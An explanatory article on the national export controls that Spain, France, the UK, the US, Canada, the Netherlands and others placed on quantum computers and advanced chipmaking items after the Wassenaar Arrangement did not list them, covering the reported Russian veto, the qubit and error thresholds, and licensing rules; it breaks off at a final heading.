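# National export controls on quantum and advanced chipmaking items outside the Wassenaar Arrangement

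## The Wassenaar Arrangement and the items it did not adopt

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on common lists of arms and sensitive civilian technology and commit to controlling exports of everything on them. Russia is a member and China is not. Between 2023 and the end of 2024, several members, including Spain, France, the United Kingdom, Canada, the United States and the Netherlands, introduced near-identical controls on quantum computers (machines that calculate with quantum states instead of ordinary bits), their components, and advanced equipment and know-how for making computer chips. The Arrangement had not listed these items. The usual explanation is that its members had discussed a common text and Russia blocked it. The European Union has since added many of the items to its common list, in 2025 and in an update the European Commission adopted in September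 2026.

An exporter who wants to send a controlled item abroad must first get a licence from a government authority, which can refuse. The requirement can be light for friendly destinations. In 2024 the United Kingdom added quantum and chipmaking items to its controls. British firms may ship these items to the EU, the United States or Japan under a standing general licence, according to Akin Gump's *International Unilateral Export Controls* (2024), a law firm's comparison of the new national lists. They must apply for a separate licence to ship to destinations that the general licence does not cover.

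A dual-use list names the items that need a licence because they have both civilian and military uses. It covers goods, software and "technology", meaning technical knowledge such as process instructions, so emailing a file abroad can count as an export. Many entries apply only to items that meet a control parameter, a measurable threshold such as a number of qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer).

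### How an item gets onto the list

The Arrangement grew out of COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western states restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members dissolved it in March 1994 and began building a successor without its East-West focus. As part of that plan, they brought Russia in during September 1995, before the new body had rules. The Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members.

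A new entry starts as a proposal from a member state. Technical specialists discuss it in the Experts Group, the subsidiary body for the control lists. The Plenary, a meeting of all members normally held each December, then decides whether to adopt it. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *About Us* page describes both bodies and adds that members keep their deliberations confidential. The new list then appears on the Arrangement's website, and governments start turning it into law, which can take months. The EU put the Plenary's December 2024 decisions into force on 15 November 2025.

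Any member can block a proposal by withholding its agreement, because every decision needs consensus. The founding text, the Initial Elements, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), applies this rule to all decisions, including the admission of new members, and contains no procedure for expelling a member. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) concludes that Russia, like any other member, can block changes to the lists, to the regime itself and to its membership. The other 41 states therefore cannot overcome an objection by reforming the regime from within.

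Members can control items beyond those on the Wassenaar lists, because the Arrangement is not a legally binding treaty and nothing in its Initial Elements prevents them from doing so. The World Trade Organization describes the Arrangement's decisions as "politically binding". Under the Initial Elements, members "will control all items" on the lists through their own legislation, although a footnote says that Russia and Ukraine regard the dual-use list as a "reference list" to help in selecting goods. Each member alone decides whether to grant a particular licence, so one may approve a sale that another has refused. If a member approves a sale of more sensitive items that is essentially the same as one a partner refused in the past three years, it must tell the other members, normally within 30 days and at most within 60.

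### Multilateral, plurilateral and unilateral controls

A control is multilateral when all members of a regime have agreed to list the item, plurilateral when several states adopt it in matching form without the agreement of the whole regime, and unilateral when one state adopts it alone. Real cases can be hard to classify this way.

On 23 June 2023 the Dutch government introduced a licence requirement for exports of certain chipmaking equipment, including the most advanced lithography machines, which are built by the Dutch company ASML. These machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Wassenaar had not agreed to the control, so it was not multilateral. It is unilateral in law because one Dutch minister issued it and Dutch officials decide on the licences. But the Dutch had first reached an understanding with the United States and Japan, and Japan had published its own rules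 a month earlier. Akin Gump notes that the Dutch and Japanese lists overlap, that Japan's covers more types of equipment, and that the Japanese and American lists do not fully match.

The Dutch rule is best described as a unilateral control made in coordination with other governments. It is plurilateral only where its entries match theirs, because talks alone do not make a control plurilateral. Akin Gump found no overlap between the 2023 Dutch rule and the British, French and Spanish quantum lists, so the rule is not evidence of what happened to a common text on quantum computers.

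### Was there a blocked draft?

The usual explanation is that the national lists share a source, that the source was a text discussed in the Wassenaar Arrangement, and that Russia kept the Plenary from adopting it. The evidence for these three claims varies in quality.

The shared source is the easiest point to establish. Akin Gump's comparison shows that Spain, France and the United Kingdom all control quantum computing technology, scanning electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, certain dry-etching equipment, and know-how for chips with gate-all-around transistors (GAAFETs), the design used in the most advanced logic chips. The numbering of the American and EU lists also matches more closely than would be likely if governments had drafted them separately. Quantum computers are entry 4A906 and GAAFET technology is 3E905 in the American list of September 2024, while in the EU list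 of 2025 they are 4A506 and 3E505. Many other entries also differ only in having a 5 in place of the first 9, including three consecutive headings for materials, 3C907 to 3C909 in the American list and 3C507 to 3C509 in the EU list.

Still, the EU acted a year later and may have just followed the American numbering, and a common text could have come from talks among allies outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. The states also did not all adopt the same items. France left out the chipmaking materials and 3D-printing equipment that the United Kingdom included, while Spain controlled printers for explosives and propellants, which neither France nor the United Kingdom did. These differences would fit states choosing from a shared list, but they would also fit states agreeing on a core set of items and each adding its own.

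*Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, describes the items as ones that "have not yet been adopted by the relevant multilateral regime". This confirms that the items were not on the common list, but not that anyone had tried to add them. The rule's background section mentions neither Wassenaar nor Russia. One phrase may suggest an earlier attempt, because the agency says it amended some existing entries "where the proposal applied" to them, but it does not explain what the proposal was or who made it. US law also requires the government to seek a regime listing for such items, so "not yet" may reflect that duty as much as any past attempt.

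British officials were similarly indirect. The UK Government's *Explanatory Note* (2024) to the new regulations says they are meant to strengthen national controls, together with like-minded countries, to "address weaknesses in the multilateral system". Akin Gump's lawyers wrote that this "presumably" referred to an impasse over Russia.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 8 September 2025 revised Annex I, the EU's common list of dual-use items. According to the accompanying memorandum, some of the new entries reflect commitments that member states made as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement but that "have not yet been added to the control list". The member states had told the Commission on 23 May 2025 that they had all accepted these commitments.

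That wording needs careful reading because the Commission may amend Annex I by itself only to reflect commitments that member states have accepted in the international regimes or under treaties. The Commission said in the 2024 White Paper that it could use this power if member states confirmed such commitments, so it needed the items to count as Wassenaar commitments. The notice of May 2025 also came well after the first national lists. The memorandum is good evidence that the items belong to Wassenaar business, but much weaker evidence that a draft was complete before Spain acted in May 2023. The White Paper strengthens that evidence somewhat, since the Commission was already referring in January 2024 to items that member states had "supported" within the regimes and that the regimes had failed to adopt.

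In the analysis section of its White Paper, the Commission wrote that "it is reported" that Russia blocked important controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar. Some pages later, in its proposals, it attributed the items' failure to "certain members, in particular Russia", without that qualification. For the reported version it cites Kevin Wolf's Senate testimony of February 2023, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*. Wolf is well placed to know, since the Senate Banking Committee's hearing notice (2023) lists him as a former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for export administration. But he was testifying as a private lawyer, three months before the first of the matching lists appeared. He is also a partner at Akin Gump, so the firm's later statement that "Russian vetoes" lay behind the national controls should not count as independent confirmation.

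Member governments, whose diplomats attend the meetings, were more reserved. The Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) took up the Commission's proposals "without necessarily agreeing with" its analysis of the international system. The governments did not deny the Commission's account of the blockage, but they had not jointly endorsed it. Their reserve may reflect confidentiality or a wish not to give up on the regime.

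Later accounts are more direct. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's client note, states that Russia has used its veto to block list updates since its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. It cites the White Paper and remarks by the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, and largely repeats the Commission's view. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter from the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute, carries more weight because SIPRI's specialists study the regimes professionally. It states that a "Russian veto" prevented consensus on several additions, and that this led a growing number of states and the EU to control items "proposed and discussed within the WA". No other account links the veto, the blocked additions and the resulting controls so directly, although the published summary does not give its sources.

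A Russian veto is the best available explanation for why the Wassenaar Arrangement did not adopt these items, and several informed sources give it. No public minutes exist to check their accounts against, and the Initial Elements treat the members' exchanges as privileged diplomatic communications. The grounds for a veto are also unknown. The passages in which the Commission, SIPRI and the law firms blame Russia include no Russian explanation, and the footnote about the "reference list" records an old Russian position on the list's purpose that has no bearing on quantum computers. Russia may have objected to these particular items, or to any new control that would mainly serve states then sanctioning it.

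### What the Arrangement still adopted

The Plenary has changed the Wassenaar lists every year since 2022, so Russia has not blocked every change. Many accounts nonetheless say that Russia has frozen the lists since then, and Hogan Lovells comes close to saying this.

At the first Plenary after the full-scale invasion, members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and on rim-driven motors for submarines, and updated the entry on high-performance computers, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022). Because of the pandemic, this was the first Plenary since 2019, so some of that work may predate the war. That is less likely for the later changes. The *2023 Outcomes* statement (2023) mentions new controls on equipment for producing certain electronic components. The *2024 Outcomes* statement (2024) lists new controls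 on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for making the metal powders used in high-performance 3D printing, and a clarified entry on coated wafers for chipmaking.

Reported additions then declined. The chair's *2025 Outcomes* statement (2025) lists updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. It names no new controls. These statements are selective and omit unsuccessful proposals, so they don't show how much Russia blocked.

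The adopted changes suggest that Wassenaar members could still agree on revised thresholds, clearer wording, deletions and, until 2024, a few narrow additions, many of them in long-established fields such as aircraft, submarines and spacecraft. Members could also agree on changes in electronics, but they did not adopt controls on quantum computers or several of the newest chipmaking techniques. The Commission described the regimes' changes of 2024 as "restricted in number" and attributed this to "the behaviour of Russia", so by its account the regimes had slowed but were still making changes.

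National and EU legislation combines changes agreed at Wassenaar with controls that Wassenaar did not adopt. The British regulations of 2024 contain the new national controls in one schedule and the amendments that Wassenaar had just agreed in another. The Department for Business and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) distinguishes between them. For the EU's 2025 revision, the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) lists the quantum computer entry alongside new power limits for laser diodes, revised specifications for oscilloscopes and the addition of ultrasonic atomisation as a process for making metal powder. That last change appears to be the powder control from the 2024 Plenary.

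The September 2026 update also incorporates Wassenaar's 2025 decisions and adds commitments that EU states had accepted within the Arrangement, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). South Korea will chair the next Plenary, due in Vienna in December 2026.

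## What the matching lists control

The national lists match most closely in their entries for quantum computers. In *Export Controls as Innovation Marketing?*, Nguyen (2025) names eleven states that adopted "virtually identical" specifications for these computers between May 2023 and October 2024.

### The quantum computer entry

Whether a quantum computer needs an export licence depends on its number of physical qubits and its C-NOT error. A physical qubit is a single two-level quantum system, counted before any error correction. A C-NOT gate is a basic two-qubit operation that flips one qubit if the other is in state 1, and the C-NOT error is its average error rate between neighbouring qubits. Makers usually publish the fidelity instead, which is 100% minus the error rate, so the table gives both. The table follows the UK Government's *The Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).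 The French Ministry of the Economy's *Arrêté du 2 février 2024 relatif aux exportations vers les pays tiers* (2024) sets the same eight tiers.

| Physical qubits | Licence needed if C-NOT error is at most | Equivalent fidelity, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 34–99 | 10⁻⁴ (1 in 10,000) | 99.99% |
| 100–199 | 10⁻³ (1 in 1,000) | 99.9% |
| 200–349 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 99.8% |
| 350–499 | 3 × 10⁻³ | 99.7% |
| 500–699 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 99.6% |
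| 700–1,099 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 99.5% |
| 1,100–1,999 | 6 × 10⁻³ | 99.4% |
| 2,000 or more | any error rate | any fidelity |

A qubit counts towards the total only if it is "fully controlled", "connected" and "working". Fully controlled means that operators can calibrate the qubit, set its initial state, apply gates to it and read out the result. Connected means that the machine can perform a two-qubit operation between any pair of its working qubits. The definition adds that this "does not necessarily entail all-to-all connectivity", so it presumably includes chips whose qubits interact directly only with their neighbours and reach distant ones through intermediate steps. Working means that the qubit can do universal quantum computation at the accuracy given in the system's specifications. A chip with 102 qubits, three of which don't work, would count as a 99-qubit machine.

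Small differences in qubit count or error can decide whether a machine needs a licence. At an error of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a 100-qubit machine needs one but a 99-qubit machine does not. At 7 × 10⁻³, the requirement starts at 2,000 qubits. A 150-qubit computer with an error of 1.2 × 10⁻³ needs no licence until its maker reduces the error to 10⁻³. Machines with fewer than 34 qubits need no licence under this entry, however accurate they are.

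The entry covers computers that run sequences of gates and "one-way" computers, which compute through a series of measurements. It exempts annealing machines, which tackle optimisation problems by letting their qubits settle into a low-energy state. The exemption has no size limit, so a 5,000-qubit annealer would need no licence under this entry.

Qubit chips, ion traps and the electronics that control and measure qubits also need a licence, but only if they are specially designed for a computer that falls within the tiers. The matching software and technology entries refer to these parts, not the complete computer. A company that emails production instructions for such a chip to a customer abroad therefore needs a licence, even if it never ships a machine.

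### Where existing machines fall

Helios, a 98-qubit computer that the American company Quantinuum launched in November 2025, falls just outside the entry. Ransford, Allman and colleagues (2025), in *Helios*, report an average two-qubit error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times the limit for a machine with fewer than 100 qubits. With two more qubits and the same error, Helios would need a licence. The published figure is for two-qubit gates in general, and the machine may need some single-qubit steps to turn its own gate into a C-NOT. Those steps have an average error of only 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, so a few would not change either conclusion.

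The figures have some support from outside the company. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, assessed Helios for the paper, which has since appeared in *Nature*, according to Sandia Lab News' *In the Mountain West, a quantum computing collaboration announces major results* (2026). The check was not fully independent, because Sandia has a research agreement with Quantinuum and a Sandia scientist co-wrote the paper. Quantinuum offers Helios for installation on customers' own premises as well as through the cloud, according to The Quantum Insider's *Illuminating Helios* (2025), so a customer abroad could buy one.

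Another American company, IonQ, lists its Forte computer at 36 qubits and 99.6% fidelity. Forte has enough qubits to be controlled, but its error rate of 4 × 10⁻³ is forty times the limit for a machine of that size.

IonQ's 256-qubit Superion is much more likely to need a licence. The error limit for a machine of its size is 2 × 10⁻³, or 99.8% fidelity, and IonQ has reported 99.99% fidelity for the technology behind it. The entry uses the machine's average error, but IonQ measured the 99.99% figure on one pair of qubits in October 2025, not across a 256-qubit system, according to eWeek's *IonQ Superion 256 Brings 256-Qubit Quantum Hardware to the Data Center*. Superion's average error could be twenty times the error measured on that pair and still be low enough to require a licence.

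### Equipment and materials for quantum computers

Many quantum computers work only close to absolute zero, which is 0 kelvin (K) or −273.15 °C. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, processors with superconducting qubits typically run at 0.02 K or below, and some other designs need less than 0.2 K. Most of the additional items help engineers cool, control, read or test such processors. The British and American lists include all the items below, while the French list includes only the cold-running chips.

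Cooling systems need a licence if they can provide at least 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 K for more than 48 hours. That is less than a thousandth of a watt, but heat is very hard to remove at such temperatures. Two-stage pulse tube coolers, which can supply the earlier stages of cooling, need a licence if they reach temperatures below 4 K and provide at least 1.5 watts of cooling power at or below 4.2 K.

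The American agency based the 600-microwatt limit on systems already on the market. Weaker systems tend to go to basic research and the strongest to the development of larger quantum computers, though the agency concedes that this distinction "is not clear-cut". Some university physics laboratories will therefore own equipment above the limit. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, gives the example of a dilution refrigerator, the usual machine for reaching these temperatures. An American exporter would need a licence to send one to a Chinese research group, and officials would start from a presumption of denial.

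The lists also cover CMOS chips that can work at or below 4.5 K. CMOS is the standard process for making logic and memory chips. Conventional CMOS chips generally work only down to about −40 °C, so engineers place a quantum computer's control electronics outside the coldest part and run cables to the qubits. More qubits need more cables, and the long connections slow the system down. Chips that tolerate extreme cold can be placed inside the refrigerator, which removes one of the main obstacles to building larger machines.

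Qubits give off very weak signals, and an ordinary amplifier would add enough noise to hide them. Parametric amplifiers avoid this by working at very low temperatures. Exporting them requires a licence if they are designed to run below 1 K at frequencies between 2 and 15 gigahertz and add almost no noise (a noise figure below 0.015 decibels).

Cryogenic wafer probers test devices while they are still on the wafer, the disc of material on which manufacturers make chips. The controls cover probers that work at or below 4.5 K and accept wafers at least 100 millimetres across. Testing at low temperatures is normally slow, but these machines let developers collect data on many qubit devices quickly.

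The controlled materials are silicon and germanium with unusually high isotopic purity. Some quantum computers store information in the spin of electrons, a magnetic property that nearby atomic nuclei can disturb if they also have spin. Silicon-28 and silicon-30 have no nuclear spin, but silicon-29 does, and it makes up nearly 5% of natural silicon. The entry covers silicon in which isotopes other than 28 and 30 make up less than 0.08%. The same limit applies to germanium, where the unwanted isotope is germanium-73. The controls cover solid material, thin layers grown on a wafer, and compounds such as oxides and fluorides. Customs officials can check purity fairly easily because suppliers normally ship these materials with a certificate of their isotopic content.

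### Chipmaking items

Several of the chipmaking entries concern GAAFETs, transistors in which the gate, which switches the current, surrounds the channel on all sides. To make one, manufacturers stack thin layers of silicon and silicon-germanium, then remove the silicon-germanium so that the gate can fill the gaps. This step requires a tool that etches sideways and leaves the silicon almost untouched. Dry-etching tools of this kind, which use gases or plasma instead of liquids, need an export licence if they remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon.

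Other dry-etching tools, which cut straight down, need a licence if they combine a pulsed radio-frequency power source, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds and a wafer holder with at least 20 individually controllable temperature elements. The Bureau says manufacturers also use such tools for FinFETs, the older transistor design. This control therefore affects more of the chip industry than the GAAFET entry does.

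The GAAFET entry covers know-how for developing or producing these transistors, including "process recipes", the exact conditions for a manufacturing step. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its version applies only to know-how for the manufacturing process at a chip factory. It does not cover chip designs, chip design software, or the vertical gate-all-around structures in 3D NAND, a stacked flash memory. A company can therefore send the layout of a GAAFET chip to a foreign factory without a licence under this entry, though other controls may apply. The agency justifies the control on the grounds that GAAFET chips are efficient, which helps with military uses and artificial intelligence, and are expected to withstand radiation better.

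Masks for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography carry the circuit pattern that the machine projects onto the wafer. The common list already covered the blank plates used to make them, so the national lists extend an existing control to the finished masks.

Two further entries are meant to protect chip designs from copying. One covers scanning electron microscopes that have a stage accurate to within 30 nanometres, produce images of more than 200 million pixels and meet several other criteria. A note exempts microscopes that accept the standard wafer carriers used in chip factories, which suggests that governments did not want to restrict routine factory inspection. The other covers software that aligns the microscope's images layer by layer and reconstructs the chip's layout or circuit diagram from them.

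The British and American lists also control metal 3D printers that monitor and correct their own work during printing, and know-how for coatings that protect heat-resistant ceramic composites, such as those in jet engines, at temperatures above 1,100 °C. The British regulations add fast processors of the kind used for artificial intelligence. The limit is a score of 6,000 combined with a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

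### The dispute over the thresholds

The first governments to control quantum computers did not explain the numerical limits they chose. Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations* reports that *New Scientist* asked dozens of countries about the limits and got no explanation. British officials replied that disclosing the reasoning would put national security at risk. Christopher Monroe of IonQ said, "I have no idea who determined the logic behind these numbers."

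The refusal left exporters and scientists with no reasoning to check. The numbers may still have had a basis that officials kept secret because it could reveal what they think a machine of a given size can do. Milan Godin, a Belgian adviser to the EU, told the magazine that his side was following "Wassenaar discussions on the exact technical control parameters relating to quantum". His statement is direct evidence that members were discussing quantum thresholds within the Arrangement, but not that they had finished a text or that Russia had blocked one.

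One possible explanation for the number 34 is that it marks the point where ordinary computers struggle to simulate a quantum computer. The simplest exact method stores one number for every possible combination of qubit values. For 34 qubits, that is 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) numbers, which take up about 275 gigabytes of memory at 16 bytes each. Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed.

This explanation works only as a rough guide to the lowest tier. A large server can hold 275 gigabytes, and researchers had simulated well over 34 qubits years before the lists appeared. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *2^n is exponential, but 2^50 is finite* discusses a preprint, mostly by IBM researchers, about simulating circuits beyond 49 qubits. The explanation fits the error limits even less well. Ransford and colleagues found that Helios operates well beyond the reach of classical simulation,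 yet it needs no licence under the entry. Being hard to simulate also does not make a computer useful. The Helios result came from a test that runs randomly chosen operations, which is a good benchmark but has little practical value.

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security published its rationale for using both the number of qubits and their error rate. The agency treats the number of qubits as a measure of engineering progress, because a machine with hundreds or thousands of them requires advances in processors, controls and readout. The error rate measures the quality of the qubits. The agency argues that the two together indicate progress better than either alone, since a small machine with excellent qubits may be easier to scale up than a large machine with poor ones. The rationale does not mention simulation.

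On this account, the limits loosen with size because larger machines can tolerate more errors and still use techniques that reduce or correct them. Error correction combines many physical qubits into a single, more reliable "logical" qubit. The quantum computing researcher Samuel Jaques explains that it works only if the physical error rate is below a threshold. The American agency says the tolerable error rate levels off at about 10⁻² once a machine has around 2,000 qubits.

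This rationale answers the complaint that the entry had no technical logic, but it leaves most of the numbers unexplained. The agency says only that the floor of 34 qubits, at the specified error rate, represents "a high level of technological sophistication". Nguyen points out that the agency does not justify each of the eight tiers and cites no study or expert body. The rationale does not explain why the error limit rises tenfold between 99 and 100 qubits, then at most doubles at each step until it disappears at 2,000 qubits. It also does not explain why a 2,000-qubit machine with an error of 5 × 10⁻² would need a licence, since such a machine could not use error correction if tolerance levels off at 10⁻².

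By one estimate, the thresholds are also well below the point where error correction makes a computer more powerful. *Estimating the Power of a Quantum Computer* (2025) puts that point at about 5,000 physical qubits for a machine with an error rate of 10⁻³. At that error rate, the controls begin at 100 qubits. Error correction can already show some benefit on smaller machines. eWeek mentions a "breakeven" error-correction result that IonQ obtained on a 40-ion device in August 2026. Breakeven normally means that a logical qubit performs at least as well as the physical ones, which is much easier to achieve than improving a whole computation.

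Code-breaking, the most common security worry about quantum computers, is further off still. Breaking RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard, would take more than a billion gates in a row, according to Jaques. A machine that just meets the limit for 34 to 99 qubits would make an error about once every 10,000 two-qubit gates. The thresholds therefore make more sense as an attempt to control promising technology early than to control machines that are already dangerous. The American rationale's emphasis on scaling supports that reading.

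Nguyen goes further, arguing that governments acted on a vision of what quantum computers might become. The main evidence is that no machine had reached the 2,000-qubit threshold. The largest processor Nguyen cites, IBM's Condor, has 1,121 qubits. But that threshold is the highest of eight, and Condor would need a licence if its error were 6 × 10⁻³ or lower. The entry now affects real products, since Superion is probably within the tiers and Helios is two qubits short of them. Nguyen is more persuasive in arguing that the controls regulate knowledge, because researchers exchange designs and production methods for qubit chips long before a complete machine is ready to ship.

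## How each state acted and how the United States joined them

Spain was the first state to put the quantum thresholds into law, in May 2023, and at least fourteen others had followed by the end of 2024. The table shows six of them.

| State | Legal instrument | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | Order ICT/534/2023, adding entries to Annex III.5 of Royal Decree 679/2014 | 7 June 2023 |
| France | Order of 2 February 2024 | 1 March 2024 |
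| United Kingdom | Export Control (Amendment) Regulations 2024, adding entries to Schedule 3 of the Export Control Order 2008 | 1 April 2024 |
| Canada | Order SOR/2024-112, adding items to Group 5 of the Export Control List | 20 July 2024 |
| United States | Interim final rule adding 18 entries to the Commerce Control List | 6 September 2024 |
| Netherlands | Ministerial regulation of 11 October 2024 | 1 December 2024 |

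The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024), a country table that accompanies the American rule, lists the other nine. The agency recognised quantum computer controls in Germany, Italy and Australia on 6 September 2024, in Denmark, Finland and Japan on 17 September, in Norway on 1 November, and in New Zealand and Slovenia on 2 December. These dates show when the agency accepted the controls as equivalent, so the national laws may be older.

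Governments expected the new rules to affect few companies. The British Department for Business and Trade held no formal consultation and expected a noticeable effect on only a small number of firms, mostly in the quantum sector. Dutch officials expected four licence applications at the start and about 25 a year after that, costing business no more than €29,000 a year. The American agency expected about 800 additional filings.

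### What the Netherlands controlled in 2023

Press reports in July 2024 listed the Netherlands among the states with the qubit limits, five months before the Dutch quantum rule took effect. The Dutch rules then in force covered only chipmaking. The University of Liège's *First EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items* describes the Dutch list of June 2023, which includes lithography machines, protective films for EUV masks and the equipment to make them, three kinds of tool for depositing or growing thin layers, and the related software and technology, but no quantum items.

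The mistake may have come from a European Commission notice of 20 October 2023. It contained both the Spanish and Dutch lists, so a reader could easily have thought each state controlled the items on both. The Dutch government widened its 2023 rule on 7 September 2024, but again only for chipmaking equipment, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024).

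A separate regulation, Staatscourant's *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024), introduced the quantum limits. It was published in the government gazette on 18 October 2024 and has the same eight tiers as the Spanish, French and British texts.

### The legal routes

Spain, France and the Netherlands relied on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation. This article lets a member state, on grounds of public security or human rights, require a licence for items not listed in Annex I. The requirement applies only to exports that leave the EU, so a Dutch company can send a quantum computer to Germany without a licence.

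Under Article 10, once the Commission has published one state's national list, authorities elsewhere in the EU can also require a licence for the items on it, even if their own country has no such list. To do so, they must tell the exporter that the items are or may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights.

A Belgian company might, for example, have wanted to sell a 120-qubit computer with an error of 5 × 10⁻⁴ to a customer in Brazil in November 2023. The machine would have fallen within the Spanish tiers, and the Commission had published the Spanish list a month earlier. Belgian officials could therefore have used Article 10 to notify the company that it needed a licence. Without that notice, the company could have shipped the machine freely. In July 2023 officials could not have used Article 10, because the Commission had not yet published Spain's list, although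 it was already in force.

The United Kingdom keeps its national controls in Schedule 3 of the Export Control Order 2008. Ministers can add goods whose export could harm the security of the United Kingdom or a friendly state. The Order applies throughout the United Kingdom, whereas the British version of the EU list covers only Great Britain, because Northern Ireland still follows the EU regulation. Companies in Northern Ireland therefore came under the quantum controls in April 2024, well before the EU added such items to Annex I.

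Canada placed its controls in Group 5 of its Export Control List, a miscellaneous group not tied to the country's commitments in the multilateral export control regimes, according to the law firm Blakes. Exporters need a permit for every destination except the United States. The controls also cover technical assistance, so a Canadian engineer who explains a controlled process to someone abroad over a video call may need a permit. Technology in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

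### How far the lists match

The quantum computer entry is almost the same in the Spanish, French and British texts. All three include the eight tiers and an unusual note that the controls can cover a machine with no permanent qubits, since photonic computers create qubits while running and then discard them.

The Spanish version, the earliest, is the least precise. The French and British texts expressly exempt annealing machines. The Spanish Ministry of Industry, Trade and Tourism's *Orden ICT/534/2023* (2023) says only, in the notes to its entry, that the entry applies to gate-based and one-way computers, so the exemption has to be inferred. The French and British entries control parts specially designed for a complete computer within the tiers, while the Spanish entry controls parts designed for anything in the entry, including the parts themselves. These differences could matter in a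 dispute over a component, but they would rarely change whether a whole machine is controlled.

The lists differ much more in length. The American country table records which partners had equivalent controls for each item, and the following counts come from its version of 2 December 2024.

| Item | Partners with equivalent controls |
|---|---|
| Quantum computers; dry-etching tools; electron microscopes for chips | 14 |
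| GAAFET know-how | 13 (all but New Zealand) |
| Cold-running CMOS chips | 13 (all but Spain) |
| Cryogenic cooling systems; cryogenic wafer probers | 6 (Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, the United Kingdom) |
| High-purity silicon and germanium; finished EUV masks; metal 3D printers; ceramic coating know-how | 5 (the same states without Germany) |

Nearly all the partners controlled the same five kinds of item, which are the five categories in the Canadian order. Only five or six partners also controlled the longer set. The description "near-identical" therefore fits the wording of shared entries, but not the lists as a whole.

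The table is a guide to foreign law and may contain errors. It shows Canada controlling everything in the entry for low-temperature electronics, including amplifiers, although Blakes mentions only the low-temperature chips. It also lists France twice, with different dates, for software used with etching tools.

This comparison excludes fast processors for artificial intelligence because the United States controls them under a separate entry. The British and Dutch lists set the same limits for them, while the 2024 French order leaves them out. Spain added controls on artificial intelligence technologies in 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Spain's export controls regime*.

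### What the numbering suggests

The numbering in the French order suggests that a longer list already existed in February 2024 and that France adopted part of it. The order numbers the electron microscopes 3B903, the GAAFET know-how 3E905 and the quantum computers 4A906, but it has no entries ending in 904, 908, 909 or 910. The American and Dutch lists later used those endings for refrigerators and wafer probers, high-purity materials and 3D printers. France would have had little reason to leave these gaps if it had been numbering a list of its own.

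The French Ministry of the Economy published its order seven months before the American rule appeared, which makes it less likely that European governments simply copied the American numbers rather than drawing on a shared source.

Other numbers look like the next free places in the existing common list. Paragraph "a" of the EU entry for electronic components, 3A001, ended at item 14, and France listed the cold-running chips as 3A901.a.15. The common entry for chipmaking equipment ended at "j", and France listed the etching tools as 3B901.k. The Spanish order sometimes uses "4.A.901", with the dots that Wassenaar lists use and EU lists normally omit. These details would make sense if officials had drafted the entries for insertion into the Wassenaar list, but they do not show that officials ever put a finished text before the Plenary.

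American officials evidently knew this numbering too. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised a German entry ending in "b.13" in its country table dated 5 September 2024. The American list has no such number, but the Dutch list published six weeks later uses it for low-noise amplifiers.

### The American licensing system

The United States placed most of the items in a new "900 series" of its control list, which separates them from items controlled under a regime. The Bureau of Industry and Security labels the series "plurilateral". The agency left a few chipmaking items in an older entry, 3B001, because it thought splitting the entry would confuse exporters.

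An exporter needs a licence to send these items anywhere in the world, including to close allies. License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) lifts this requirement for states that have equivalent controls on the same item. The agency decides eligibility item by item, so a state can qualify for quantum computers but not for the refrigerators that cool them. Few other exceptions are available, and they mostly cover cases such as replacement parts and shipments for the US government.

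If the exception does not apply, the exporter must apply for a licence. Officials presume approval for exports to Country Group A:1, which consists of most Wassenaar members but not Russia. They presume denial for countries in groups D:1 and D:5, which include China and Russia. For all other destinations they decide case by case, weighing whether the export could add to the military potential of a country in the D groups or destabilise the destination's region.

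The rule took effect on the day it was published, but exporters of quantum items to Group A:1 had 60 days, until 5 November 2024, to comply. The agency wanted to give them time to apply for licences and set up internal checks. The delay did not apply to chipmaking items or to quantum items going to China.

The regulation cites the country table by date, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has to amend the regulation when it updates the table. It did so in October 2024 with *Updated License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC) Eligible Items and Destinations* (2024). The latest version of the table appears to be that of 2 December 2024, but a text of the regulation on the Bureau's website still cites the 17 September version, which predates the recognition of Norway, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovenia. An exporter relying on the recognition of one of those four states would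 need to check which version is legally in force.

### One refrigerator, several destinations

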